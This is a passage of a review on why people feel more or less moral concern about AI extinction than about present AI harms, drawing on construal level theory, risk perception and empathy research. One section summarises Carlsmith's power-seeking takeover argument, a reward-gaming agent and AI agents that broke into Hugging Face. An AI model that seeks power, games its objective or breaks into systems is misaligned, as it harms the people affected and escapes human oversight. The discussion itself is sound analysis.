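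The explanation was a flaw in the measure that a reviewer had noticed before data collection. The abstract descriptions on the form tend to be more pleasant than the concrete ones. For example, "securing the house" sounds more admirable than "putting a key in the lock". When Calderon and colleagues asked 602 other people to rate how positive the descriptions were, the abstract ones scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher. Participants had apparently described the person who resembled them in kinder terms. With pleasantness held constant, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006.

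Pleasantness also slightly masked the effect of time. For activities whose two descriptions are equally pleasant, Calderon and colleagues estimated a d of 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. That is firmer evidence that some effect exists, but the effect still amounts to only about 53 pairs in 100.

### The defenders' reply

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the replication's samples included many inattentive people and people who were not reading in their native language, and that some translations changed the original meaning. It also argues that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness, and that the checks on them did not test the manipulations participants had received. The commentary reports a reanalysis of part of the data and a new replication, both of which found that distance in time makes people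 think more abstractly.

In the time experiment, 21.5% of participants failed a multiple-choice question about the date in their instructions, but that much inattention can't explain the result. If those people had ignored the date entirely while everyone else responded to it, the effect among the attentive would be about 0.10 instead of 0.08. Inattention could have reduced an effect of 0.92 to 0.08 only if more than 90% of participants had ignored the date. When Calderon and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the question, the estimate was still 0.08, though its interval now just included zero.

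The criticism of the translations is harder to assess. Independent translators checked the materials by translating them back, and the results did not differ detectably between the 15 languages or between the 27 countries and regions. But each laboratory had only about 37 people in each experiment, so a poor result in a language used by only one or two laboratories could have gone unnoticed. The data do rule out the possibility that the theory works well in most places and badly in a few. Calderon and colleagues estimated that the true effect of time in a new laboratory would most likely fall between −0.13 and 0.29, a range well below 0.92.

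The checks suggest that the manipulations were not weak. People rated "next year" as much further off than "tomorrow" (d = 0.98), and the differences were larger for the other three distances. But the defenders are right that these checks were indirect. Participants rated the instructions from an experiment they hadn't taken part in, so nobody reported how distant the activities had felt while they were filling in the form. "Next year" is also vague, since it could mean a few weeks away for someone who took part in December. Even so, this was almost exactly the wording Liberman and Trope had used in 1998. If it is too weak to affect people's thinking, the large effect in the original experiment needs another explanation.

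The point about pleasantness is correct, and Calderon and colleagues made it themselves. It removes the evidence that social distance has the opposite of the predicted effect, but it isn't evidence for the predicted effect.

Both sides therefore find that distance in time has some effect on abstraction, and they disagree mainly over how large and reliable it is. The effect might be larger with a better measure: Calderon and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a modified form appeared to give larger and more consistent effects of time. They also accept that the original form covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction, since it distinguishes why from how but ignores, for example, whether people sort things into broad or narrow categories. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions of design and measurement, and asks researchers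 to stop judging replications as successes or failures. That is sensible, but anyone who uses the theory to explain opinions about AI still has to say how large an effect they are relying on.

Other replications make it less likely that Calderon and colleagues were unlucky in their choice of measure. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already repeated two experiments on likelihood with 115 and 120 people, where the originals had 20 and 34, and found no effect. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports replications of 20 published studies, selected at random so that the team could not choose only weak ones. Each replication had 2.5 times as many people as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d below about 0.2.

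### Experiments on moral judgement

The moral prediction could still be true, because distance might affect moral judgement without making people think more abstractly. Eyal and colleagues tested it in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* with four experiments, three that presented stories as near or distant in time and one that varied social distance. Distance made people condemn bad acts more and praise good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, more. The samples were again small, with 40 to 58 people in each of the three experiments that other researchers later repeated.

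*Moral Concerns Are Greater for Temporally Distant Events* (2009), by Agerström and Björklund, supported the prediction for situations in which selfish motives clash with altruistic ones. People judged others more harshly for failing to act altruistically when the situation was further in the future. The dispute over AI involves a similar clash, since critics accuse companies of putting profit ahead of other people's safety.

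Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, set out to build on these results and found the reverse. They changed how abstractly people were thinking without mentioning distance. Half of their 34 students wrote why they would improve their health, then the reason for that reason, and so on. The others wrote how they would do it, in more and more concrete steps. All the students then judged four acts, including the incest story, cheating in an exam and eating a dead pet dog. On a scale where 5 was the harshest judgement, the students who had thought concretely averaged 3.67 and those who had thought abstractly averaged 2.55.

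Gong and Medin found the same pattern in three more experiments. One used stories closer to student life, such as one about a girl at a party who leaves a friend in danger of alcohol poisoning. In another, students judged good deeds, and those thinking concretely praised the deeds more. In the third, students first named either a broader category or a particular example for words such as "dog".

Finally, Gong and Medin repeated one of the 2008 experiments on time with 36 students, using materials from Tal Eyal, the 2008 paper's lead author. The students judged acts more harshly when they imagined them happening tomorrow rather than a year later. The averages printed in Gong and Medin's paper show the opposite, apparently by mistake, but other researchers who had the original data confirm that the students judged the nearer acts more harshly. Eyal also repeated two of Gong and Medin's experiments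 in Israel. One result was in the same direction as theirs but not statistically significant, and the other showed almost no effect.

Gong and Medin had trouble publishing these findings because editors told them to resolve the conflict with the earlier paper first. They observed that Eyal and colleagues would have faced the same demand if the two sets of results had come out in the opposite order. Such demands can make the published literature more consistent than the full set of experiments.

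They suggested several reasons why concrete thinking might make people harsher. Concrete facts are easier to picture and often carry more weight than abstract statements. An analysis of the Nuremberg trials found that prosecutors emphasized very concrete descriptions of what the defendants had done. The students may also have seen the mitigating details as poor excuses, in which case the details made the acts look worse to them but better to the Israeli participants.

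In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the question with 353 students in Belgrade and data from the two other laboratories. They preregistered their plan and obtained the original stories.

| What they varied | Belgrade result | Pooled result from all laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Time, for bad acts | No clear effect (116 people) | No clear effect (210 people) |
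| Time, for good acts | No clear effect (84 people) | No clear effect (131 people) |
| Social distance, for bad acts | Harsher when distant (105 people) | Harsher when distant (145 people) |
| Abstract or concrete thinking, for bad acts | Harsher when concrete (48 people) | Harsher when concrete (163 people) |

When judging bad acts set in the near or distant future, participants in Israel were harsher about distant acts, those in the United States were harsher about near ones, and those in Serbia showed no clear difference. The pooled effect was −0.07, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.19, which is too wide to exclude a small effect. There is no sign of the strong effect reported in the 2008 paper.

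The effect of social distance was larger, at about 0.62, but construal level theory isn't the only explanation for it. Participants judged each act either from their own point of view or from that of someone they knew. Someone who thinks she is more tolerant than her acquaintances would predict harsher judgements from them, whatever she thought about the act.

Across the three laboratories, people who had just been thinking concretely judged bad acts more harshly than people who had been thinking abstractly, with an effect of 0.34. This result contradicts the theory most directly, because the theory predicts the opposite effect at the one step that connects abstraction to moral judgement.

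*Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes*, a review, suggests that the findings may differ because people hold different core values, because some judge by consequences and others by rules, and because different methods of inducing abstract thinking may have different effects. These explanations are plausible. When thinking abstractly, someone who judges by consequences might focus on the number of deaths and care more about extinction, while someone who judges by rules might focus on the right to equal treatment and care more about the benefits claimants. But if the theory allows for either result, it doesn't predict which harm will get more moral concern unless researchers first measure people's values and state in advance who should respond in which way.

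### What the theory can still explain about AI

Even on generous assumptions, the theory predicts that an event's date has very little effect on moral judgement. Suppose that moving an event from tomorrow to next year makes people think more abstractly by 0.08 standard deviations, as in the multilab replication, and that each additional standard deviation of abstraction makes moral judgement harsher by half a standard deviation, a strong effect in the direction the theory predicts. The date would then change moral judgement by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who imagined the later event would judge more harshly about 51 times in 100. An experiment would need almost 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Critics who say that distance makes people neglect present harms have a much larger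 effect in mind.

A defender of the theory could fairly object that the difference between tomorrow and next year is trivial compared with the decades that may separate us from extinction, and that Calderon and colleagues tested nothing so remote. Some evidence against this objection is that the effect on abstraction was no larger in the laboratories where the distances felt further apart. But this variation between laboratories may have been too narrow to show what a gap of 30 years would do. Experiments that vary the date of future AI, or of climate damage, test longer gaps more directly.

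Distance might also affect moral judgement without changing how abstractly people think. People may care less about a distant event because they think it can still be prevented, or more because it would affect their grandchildren. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could produce the large consequences reported in the older literature, and they suggest looking for explanations that don't need the theory. If one of those is right, distance would still affect moral concern about AI, but construal level theory would not explain why.

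The theory is more useful as an account of how people describe harms. Distance hardly affected scores on the Behavior Identification Form, but telling people to think abstractly or concretely affected them strongly. The effect of these instructions was d = 1.42, which means that someone told to think abstractly would outscore someone told to think concretely in about 84 of 100 pairs. So the wording of a text about AI can probably change how abstractly its readers think far more than the date in it can. A journalist can describe present bias abstractly, as a percentage gap in error rates, or future extinction concretely, as a sequence of events in a particular city.

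If Gong and Medin are right about concrete thinking, such choices would affect moral concern in the opposite direction from the critics' complaint. The story of a named claimant with unpaid rent and an official who ignored her letters should provoke more condemnation than a general warning about the end of humanity. That would fit the rise in searches for "AI regulation" after the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. But the evidence for this effect is thin, because the pooled result comes from 163 people in three laboratories, who judged scenarios about incest and dead pets.

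## Other explanations and what each predicts

If the date of a harm has only a tiny effect on moral concern through construal level, something else probably explains why some people feel more concern about extinction from AI than about biased software. The obvious candidates are the size of the loss, dread, films and trust in expert forecasts. Other psychological tendencies favour present harms, and they matter as much here because most of the public ranks extinction below nearer dangers. Ordinary polls can hardly distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could, because they predict different results when a researcher changes only the date, size or probability of a harm.

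### Expected harm

People may care more about extinction simply because it would be so much worse. The formula is the one behind Price's rule of risk management:

expected harm = probability × size

Suppose, as an invented example, that biased software is certain to take 1% of a life's value from each of 10 million people, through lost jobs and refused loans. The total is 10 million × 0.01 = 100,000 lives. If AI also has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected harm is 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives, or 800 times as much. The two harms are equal when the probability of extinction is 100,000 / 8 billion = 0.00125%, about 1 in 80,000. Anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than that should be more concerned about the software.

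Economists often discount the future, giving a harm less weight for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a harm 50 years away counts for 1 / 1.05^50 = 0.087 of the same harm today. The 80 million lives shrink to about 7 million, still 70 times the present harm, and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 7,000. The two harms would be equal if extinction were about 137 years away. Discounting money makes sense because people can invest it, but many philosophers see no reason for a death in 2076 to matter less than a death today.

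The example also assumes that a hundred people each losing 1% of a life's value is as bad as one death, which many people would reject. And it leaves out the unfairness of discrimination.

Expected harm can explain people's concern even if they do no arithmetic, as long as their concern rises with the size and probability of a harm. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones and about equal in impact. Given those ratings, they should be more concerned about present harms, which fits the polls. By the same rule, specialists who see a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years would be more concerned about catastrophe.

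Expected harm and construal level theory differ most clearly in what they predict about probability. Construal level theory treats an unlikely event as a distant one, so it predicts that people will condemn a company more for taking a 1 in 1,000 risk with other people's lives than for taking a 1 in 2 risk. Expected harm predicts that they will condemn the 1 in 2 risk more.

### Future generations and poorly supported probabilities

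Longtermists also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. They argue that a person's life matters equally whenever it takes place, and that the future could contain far more people than the present. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8 billion people would otherwise be alive at any one time for the next 10,000 years, each living 80 years. That makes a trillion lives, so a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 billion lives. The break-even probability falls to 1 in 10 million.

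The argument depends on not discounting future lives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, all those lives together count for only about 2 billion, fewer than the people alive today. The argument also predicts that a longtermist should see an enormous difference between a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone, because only the second prevents all future lives. Someone who counts only the living should see a small difference, since the death tolls are similar.

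Some philosophers deny that the world becomes better when it contains more happy people, and for them the trillion lives never enter the sum. Others doubt the probability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which predicts that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, at a reasonable cost.
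2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each of the six steps a probability assuming the earlier steps hold, so the overall probability is their product. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 26%, while someone who gives every step 20% gets 0.006%, about 4,000 times lower. At 15% per step, the product falls just below the break-even point in the first example. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore reverse the comparison with biased software.

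Thorstad focuses on the claim that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Catastrophe requires systems that would pursue power even if it meant permanently subjugating humanity. He finds that known failures fall far short of this and often involve very simple systems. In one case, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. When he told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

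That refusal is weak evidence, because a model that can state the moral objection may still not act on it when pursuing a goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Thorstad's more general point still holds, since a break-in is far less serious than the subjection of humanity. But he shows only that the leading arguments fail to establish a high probability, and the actual probability may still be high.

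### Dread and catastrophic potential

Many people don't judge a risk simply by multiplying its probability by its size. Kasperson et al. (1988) pointed out that this formula assumes society should be indifferent between a likely small harm and an unlikely large one with the same expected value. Research on risk perception had already shown that most people also consider whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could cause a catastrophe. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a study of attitudes in Germany and China, treats expected value as only one way of understanding risk.

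Much of this research goes back to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarized it in *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many scales and looked for the qualities behind the ratings. *High impact low probability events*, a 2026 review, describes the two main ones. "Dread risk" combines fear, catastrophic potential and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers new, hard-to-observe hazards whose harm is delayed. According to the review, lay people's judgements of risk follow these two qualities closely, while experts rely more on estimates of deaths.

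Extinction from AI has nearly all of these features. It would kill everyone at once, against their will, through a technology that few people understand. The biased hiring system is also unfair and hard to observe, but it can't cause a catastrophe in a single day.

A test of dread would hold expected harm constant. Researchers could describe a system certain to cause 1,000 deaths, either one at a time over a year or all in one afternoon. Dread predicts more concern about the single disaster. Expected harm predicts equal concern, and so does construal level theory, because the number of people who die together isn't a form of distance. A later harm might also cause more fear, since delay is one of the features of unknown risk, but construal level theory would predict the same. To separate these two explanations, researchers could use a familiar delayed harm, such as lung cancer from smoking.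 If unfamiliarity causes the fear, delay should then add little to it.

Present benefits may also affect the comparison. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that across many technologies, people who see more benefit tend to see less risk. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may therefore play down its present harms, but extinction has no benefit that would lead them to play down that risk.

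Dread does not easily explain the polls. If it dominated people's judgements, extinction should not have come last in the October 2026 list of AI risks, unless most respondents were rating likelihood or did not believe in the danger enough to dread it.

### Vividness, films and human-like machines

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as the availability heuristic. It can increase concern about either present harms or future risks. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why stories about teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots had such an effect on the public. Hollywood has supplied examples of future AI risks.

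*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites an analysis of the 134 highest-rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots in them, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could interact almost as people do. In the typical plot, humans treat the machines as inferior, the machines want to survive, and humanity ends up in danger. The paper also reports an earlier finding that actual harms from AI did not go viral on social media.

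A machine with intentions makes a better story than a scoring formula. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews theories that people are quick to see intentions because mistaking a bush for a predator is safer than missing a real one. Science fiction then reinforces the habit. The paper does not test whether any of this raises concern about AI.

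The experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) suggest that when people think of an AI as sentient, they also tend to think of it as autonomous, and that this combination may make it seem more threatening. Stories about machines that reason or act for themselves might therefore frighten people more than stories about machines that only feel.

Wording alone seems to affect opinions much less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Most participants read about either language models or recommendation systems, described in human-like or plain language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models think, while the other said that nobody fully understands their mechanisms. On 12 of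 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading could change opinions, but the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive.

Reading a few pages of prose is very different from watching films over a lifetime, and Hou and colleagues say that gradual exposure may have effects they couldn't detect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that phrases such as "the model thinks" cause much of the public's fear of AI.

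If people judge a harm by how easily they can picture it, as the availability heuristic suggests, a concrete description should increase concern, whether the harm is near or far. Under construal level theory's account of moral judgement, by contrast, a concrete description should make judgement milder.

### Whether people believe the forecast

Films may also make extinction harder to believe. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control, but also make it seem as fictional as superhero villains.

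People who say a danger is distant may mean that it is improbable. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that many respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence to be more than 20 years away, if it came at all. The paper suggests that they may think such large changes take time, or that they may doubt superintelligence is feasible. If doubt explains the late dates, low concern about distant risks reflects disbelief much more than distance in time.

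Beliefs about AI risk can change quickly in a receptive group. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion about existential risk at Harvard. The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. After the event, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend and its median estimate was already 50%, so these results are no reason to expect a similar response from the general public. Some people may also have given the answers they thought the organizers wanted.

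To isolate the effect of credibility, researchers could give all respondents the same forecast, with the same date and probability, but attribute it to a panel of scientists for half of them and to a technology executive for the rest. The credibility explanation predicts that the two groups will differ in concern. Construal level theory predicts no difference, as long as neither source makes the event seem closer.

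Disbelief would also weaken many of the other tests, because respondents may privately replace a stated probability with their own.

### Harsher judgement of the future than of the past

Some present harms have already happened, while extinction has not, and there is some evidence that people judge future wrongs more severely than past ones. In six of the seven studies in Caruso's *When the future feels worse than the past* (2010), people judged the same transgression more harshly when it was going to happen than when it had already happened. In the seventh, they thought a future donation more generous than an identical past one. He proposed that emotions prepare us to act, so future events provoke stronger feelings than past ones, which we can no longer change, and those feelings affect moral judgement.

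Burns, Caruso and Bartels added that the future seems more uncertain and easier to control, which makes a future wrong look more intentional and therefore more deserving of punishment. In *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions*, Sjastad and Baumeister (2019) similarly found, across four studies with 915 people, that participants blamed themselves more for future misdeeds than for past ones and gave themselves more credit for future good deeds. Expected emotions and concern for their own reputation appeared to explain this.

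*Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry* (El Habibi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) closely repeated the first of Caruso's moral studies, on judgements of other people's acts, and found no difference between past and future. It also failed to reproduce two earlier experiments on how much money people think past and future events are worth. Caruso's entry in the FORRT replication atlas, which tracks repeat studies, lists no other attempt. Six of his studies therefore remain unrepeated, and judgements of oneself are a separate matter, but the effect is a weak basis for explaining anything about AI.

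Even if the asymmetry between past and future events were well established, it would not fit this case well. A biased hiring system that has rejected applicants for two years will reject more next month, and people can still prevent that. The asymmetry would lead people to give extinction more weight only if they thought of present harms as already over.

Caruso's account predicts that moral judgments suddenly become harsher as an act moves from yesterday to tomorrow, but no harsher as it moves from next year to 2050. It would be easy to distinguish from construal level theory, which treats a year ago and a year ahead as equally distant.

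### Forces that favour present harms

Present bias pushes concern towards harms happening now. Steady discounting takes the same percentage off for every year of delay, but present bias takes an extra amount off as soon as the harm is no longer immediate. In an invented case with a 5% discount rate and a present bias that multiplies everything after today by 0.7, a harm next year counts for 0.7 / 1.05 = 0.67 of the same harm now, and a harm the year after counts for 0.63. The first year of delay removes a third of the weight, and the second removes about a twentieth of what remains. Concern should therefore fall sharply between this year and next but only slightly between 2050 and 2051. Construal level theory predicts the opposite, that concern rises with delay. Economists developed present bias to explain choices about people's own money and pleasures, and it may not apply to harm suffered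 by strangers.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that people also avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, and play down or reject the message that reminded them. They don't test this. They also give a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of the Second World War. That may be right, but it would mean that people responded because the danger was familiar, and that fear of death didn't stop them.

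If people do avoid thoughts of death, that avoidance should weaken when extinction is set beyond the reader's lifetime. Concern would then rise with delay, as construal level theory also predicts. The two explanations differ on harms that kill nobody. If a wave of fraud were moved from 2030 to 2130, construal level theory predicts more concern, while avoidance alone predicts no change.

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame poor intuition for exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year for ten years grows 1,024-fold, but someone who assumes that it will keep adding the first year's increase expects it to grow 11-fold. Even educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. If AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate, people with this bias will expect dangerous AI too late and underestimate its probability. But these estimates are mistaken only if the growth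 continues, which is disputed. The bias should not affect an experiment that states the date and probability, because respondents don't have to estimate them.

The evidence for personal relevance is stronger. People remember information more easily when they relate it to themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people also respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 people in the United States sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which was the most and which the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and existential risk ranked last overall.

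Personal relevance explains this ranking better than timing does. Inequality and mental health also scored poorly, even though AI is already causing some of the harm in both areas, while much of the fear about jobs concerns the future. However, the test measured what would move people to act, so it is weak evidence about moral concern. In focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain.

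Research on other topics suggests that personal relevance can make a hypothetical danger matter more. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own life. In one experiment with 1,007 people, some spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Others read a fixed story about science, and the rest used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites.

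| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with the fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for protective policies, compared with the fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for protective policies, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

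The program made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but it changed policy views strongly only for satellites, which Ashkinaze and colleagues describe as less polarizing than science funding. Bringing a risk closer increased support for preventing it, whereas Eyal, Liberman and Trope argue that distance makes moral judgement stronger. The conflict is indirect, because a person can want satellites protected without thinking anyone has done wrong. Extinction from AI is at least as divisive as science funding, so a personal story about it might make the danger feel close without changing opinions about policy much.

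### The predictions side by side

In each column of the table, one feature of a harm changes while the description, the victims and the other two features stay the same. "Concern" means moral concern. The last four explanations were developed to explain choice, attention or worry, and may not extend to moral concern.

| Explanation | The harm comes later | The harm is larger | The harm is more likely |
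|---|---|---|---|
| Construal level theory | Rises, very slightly on current evidence | No clear prediction | Falls, because a likely event seems closer |
| Expected harm without discounting | No change | Rises in proportion | Rises in proportion |
| Expected harm with a 5% discount | Falls by about 5% a year | Rises in proportion | Rises in proportion |
| Longtermism | Almost no change | Leaps when the harm ends humanity | Rises in proportion |
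| Dread | Rises only if delay makes the harm less familiar | Leaps when many people would die at once | Changes little |
| Vividness and availability | No change if the harm is as easy to picture | Changes little unless it is easier to picture | Changes little |
| Credibility | Changes only if the date makes the forecast harder or easier to believe | May fall if the claim sounds far-fetched | Rises only as far as people believe the figure |
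| Past-future asymmetry | Leaps between yesterday and tomorrow, then no change | No clear prediction | May fall, because uncertainty heightens emotion |
| Present bias | Falls sharply after today, then slowly | Rises | Rises |
| Avoidance of death | Rises once the harm falls after the respondent's lifetime | Falls if the respondent would now be among the dead | Falls if the respondent would be among the dead |
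| Poor intuition for growth | No change if the survey states the date | No change | No distortion if the survey states the probability |
| Personal relevance | Falls once it no longer affects the respondent or their family | Rises only if it now reaches them | Rises mainly among people at risk |

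## Experiments on concern for people and harms far off in time

Present bias predicts that people care less about a harm the further it lies in the future, while construal level theory predicts that they judge it more harshly. Psychologists have tested this outside AI by describing the same suffering to different people and changing only the year it happens. People usually feel somewhat less for future victims than for present ones, and give them lower moral standing. A short exercise can raise concern for future people, but this often does little to increase support for action.

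### Less distress over the same pain

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) report four experiments with 4,698 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 399 people read about Mary, who trips on her daily jog, breaks her ankle and is left in severe pain. Some read that this happened in 2022 and others that it happened in 2047. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how distressed they felt and how much pain Mary was in. Those who read about 2047 felt less distress (d = 0.23). A second experiment with 672 people, in which Mary starts wheezing on a walk, gave a similar result (d = 0.28).

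Participants expected Mary to be in about the same pain in either year, so Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people recognize future pain but care less about it. However, in both experiments people expected slightly less pain in the future (d of about 0.15). Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but a difference of that size would be in a combined sample of 1,071 people. A further experiment that asked only about pain found no difference, though. At most, then, a small part of the lower distress comes from expecting Mary to suffer less.

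The third experiment set the suffering 200 years ahead, so the victims could not be anyone the participants knew or their grandchildren. Empathy, which now combined distress and concern, averaged 5.33 for the future victim and 6.03 for the present one (d = 0.34). The gap was only a little wider than at 25 years. Steady discounting at 5% a year would leave less than a ten-thousandth of a harm's weight after 200 years, so even allowing for a crude nine-point scale, people's feelings don't follow that rule. An early drop that then levels off looks more like present bias, though no one in these experiments read about suffering one or two years away.

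Before rating their empathy, the 2,448 people in this experiment could give any share of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a real charity that reduces air pollution. They read that the gift would help people with respiratory illnesses, either today or 200 years from now. On average, people gave $10.50 for present victims and $9.89 for future ones, a difference of 61 cents (d = 0.09). Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the choices of only five of them, drawn at random.

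Coleman and DeSteno attribute the smaller gifts to lower empathy. But because people gave first and rated their empathy afterwards, those who had given less may have reported less empathy to match their gifts. Some may also have given less because they doubted that money spent now would help anyone's lungs in two centuries.

In the last experiment, some of the people who read about a Mary living 200 years from now spent 30 seconds picturing the expression on her face and the sounds she made. They felt about as much empathy as people who read about a present-day Mary, while those who only read about the future Mary felt less. No group did the same exercise for the present-day Mary. The exercise might have raised empathy for her just as much, in which case the gap would remain.

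Coleman and DeSteno explain why future suffering moves people less by using the same theory as Eyal, Liberman and Trope, but they make a different prediction. They expect people to feel less about distant events because people picture such events abstractly. Both predictions could be right, because someone may feel little for a distant victim and still condemn a distant wrong on principle. Mary's case can't test the prediction about condemnation, because nobody wrongs her.

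In the second experiment, people who had imagined Mary in 2048 felt less distress than those who had imagined her in 2023, but they agreed more strongly that we should value the lives of people born 25, 50 or 100 years from now as much as lives today (4.33 against 3.81 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.32). A follow-up that included people who had read no story confirmed that imagining the future victim had strengthened this belief. Empathy is therefore a poor measure of moral concern, and a study of distress alone would have missed the increase in concern.

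Participants also chose between treating 3 people for a respiratory disease now and treating 300 people in 50 years. On average, they leaned towards the 3 people. If discounting were the only reason, they would have to be discounting future patients by more than 9.6% a year, since 1.096^50 is about 100. More likely, some of them thought that doctors would have a cure by then. People who had imagined Mary in 2048 leaned less strongly towards the present patients (d = 0.34).

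### How many generations count

Other researchers ask about moral standing directly, which is closer to moral concern than distress is. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a bias towards the present in five studies with 1,652 people. An earlier version of the paper (Law, Syropoulos and others, 2023), with four studies and 823 people, reports that participants felt less obligation and moral concern towards people, and were less willing to help them, the further in the future those people lived.

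In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked Americans how many future generations, of 25 years each, we should consider when making collective decisions. The title refers to the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy's principle that people should consider how a decision will affect the seventh generation after them. Most participants went a little further, and the average was about nine generations, or 225 years. For government decisions, the average was about eight.

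These averages probably overstate how far ahead a typical person looks. The answers varied so widely (standard deviation 17) that a few very large numbers must have pulled the average up. The question also began by telling people that most of them share an obligation to protect the world for future generations. When Law and colleagues instead had people rate their obligation to successive groups of generations, or divide a fixed amount of moral concern among them, the ratings fell almost to zero after about 50 generations, or 1,250 years. Even someone who gave full weight to everyone up to that point would count only an eighth of the trillion future lives in the previous section's longtermist example.

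A minority of people don't reduce their concern with distance in time. Researchers identify them by asking how much they agree with longtermist statements about people 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. Anyone who scores at least 75 out of 100 for the nearest date, and no lower for the later ones, counts as impartial between generations. Law and colleagues put this group at 20% to 25% of respondents, though their other work gives a range of 3% to 20%. In the question about collective decisions, the impartial group wanted people to consider about 19 generations.

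Law and colleagues also cite research in which participants, on average, rated it morally worse to do the most good for future people than to help fewer people closer to the present. Participants also thought that those who chose the future were less trustworthy and made worse friends and leaders. A donor who funds research on extinction for the sake of the far future can therefore expect some suspicion from the public.

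*Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* suggests that this pattern arises because future people are strangers who can neither return a favour nor punish a wrong, so the usual pressures to treat others well are missing. Even so, according to the paper, most people value the welfare of future generations for its own sake.

### Widening concern, with and without a trade-off

If moral concern is limited, more concern for future people means less for someone else. The usual questionnaire doesn't force this trade-off, because it lets people place everyone in the innermost circle of concern. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) used that kind of questionnaire in *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, which covered 4,032 people. They found that people with longtermist beliefs also had more moral regard for present-day outsiders and for nature than other people did.

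That result is only weak evidence against the criticism that longtermists neglect people alive today, because it is a correlation. Someone who tends to pick the top of every scale would be classified as a longtermist and would also rate outsiders highly. Since participants didn't have to choose between groups, their answers don't show whom longtermists would help first.

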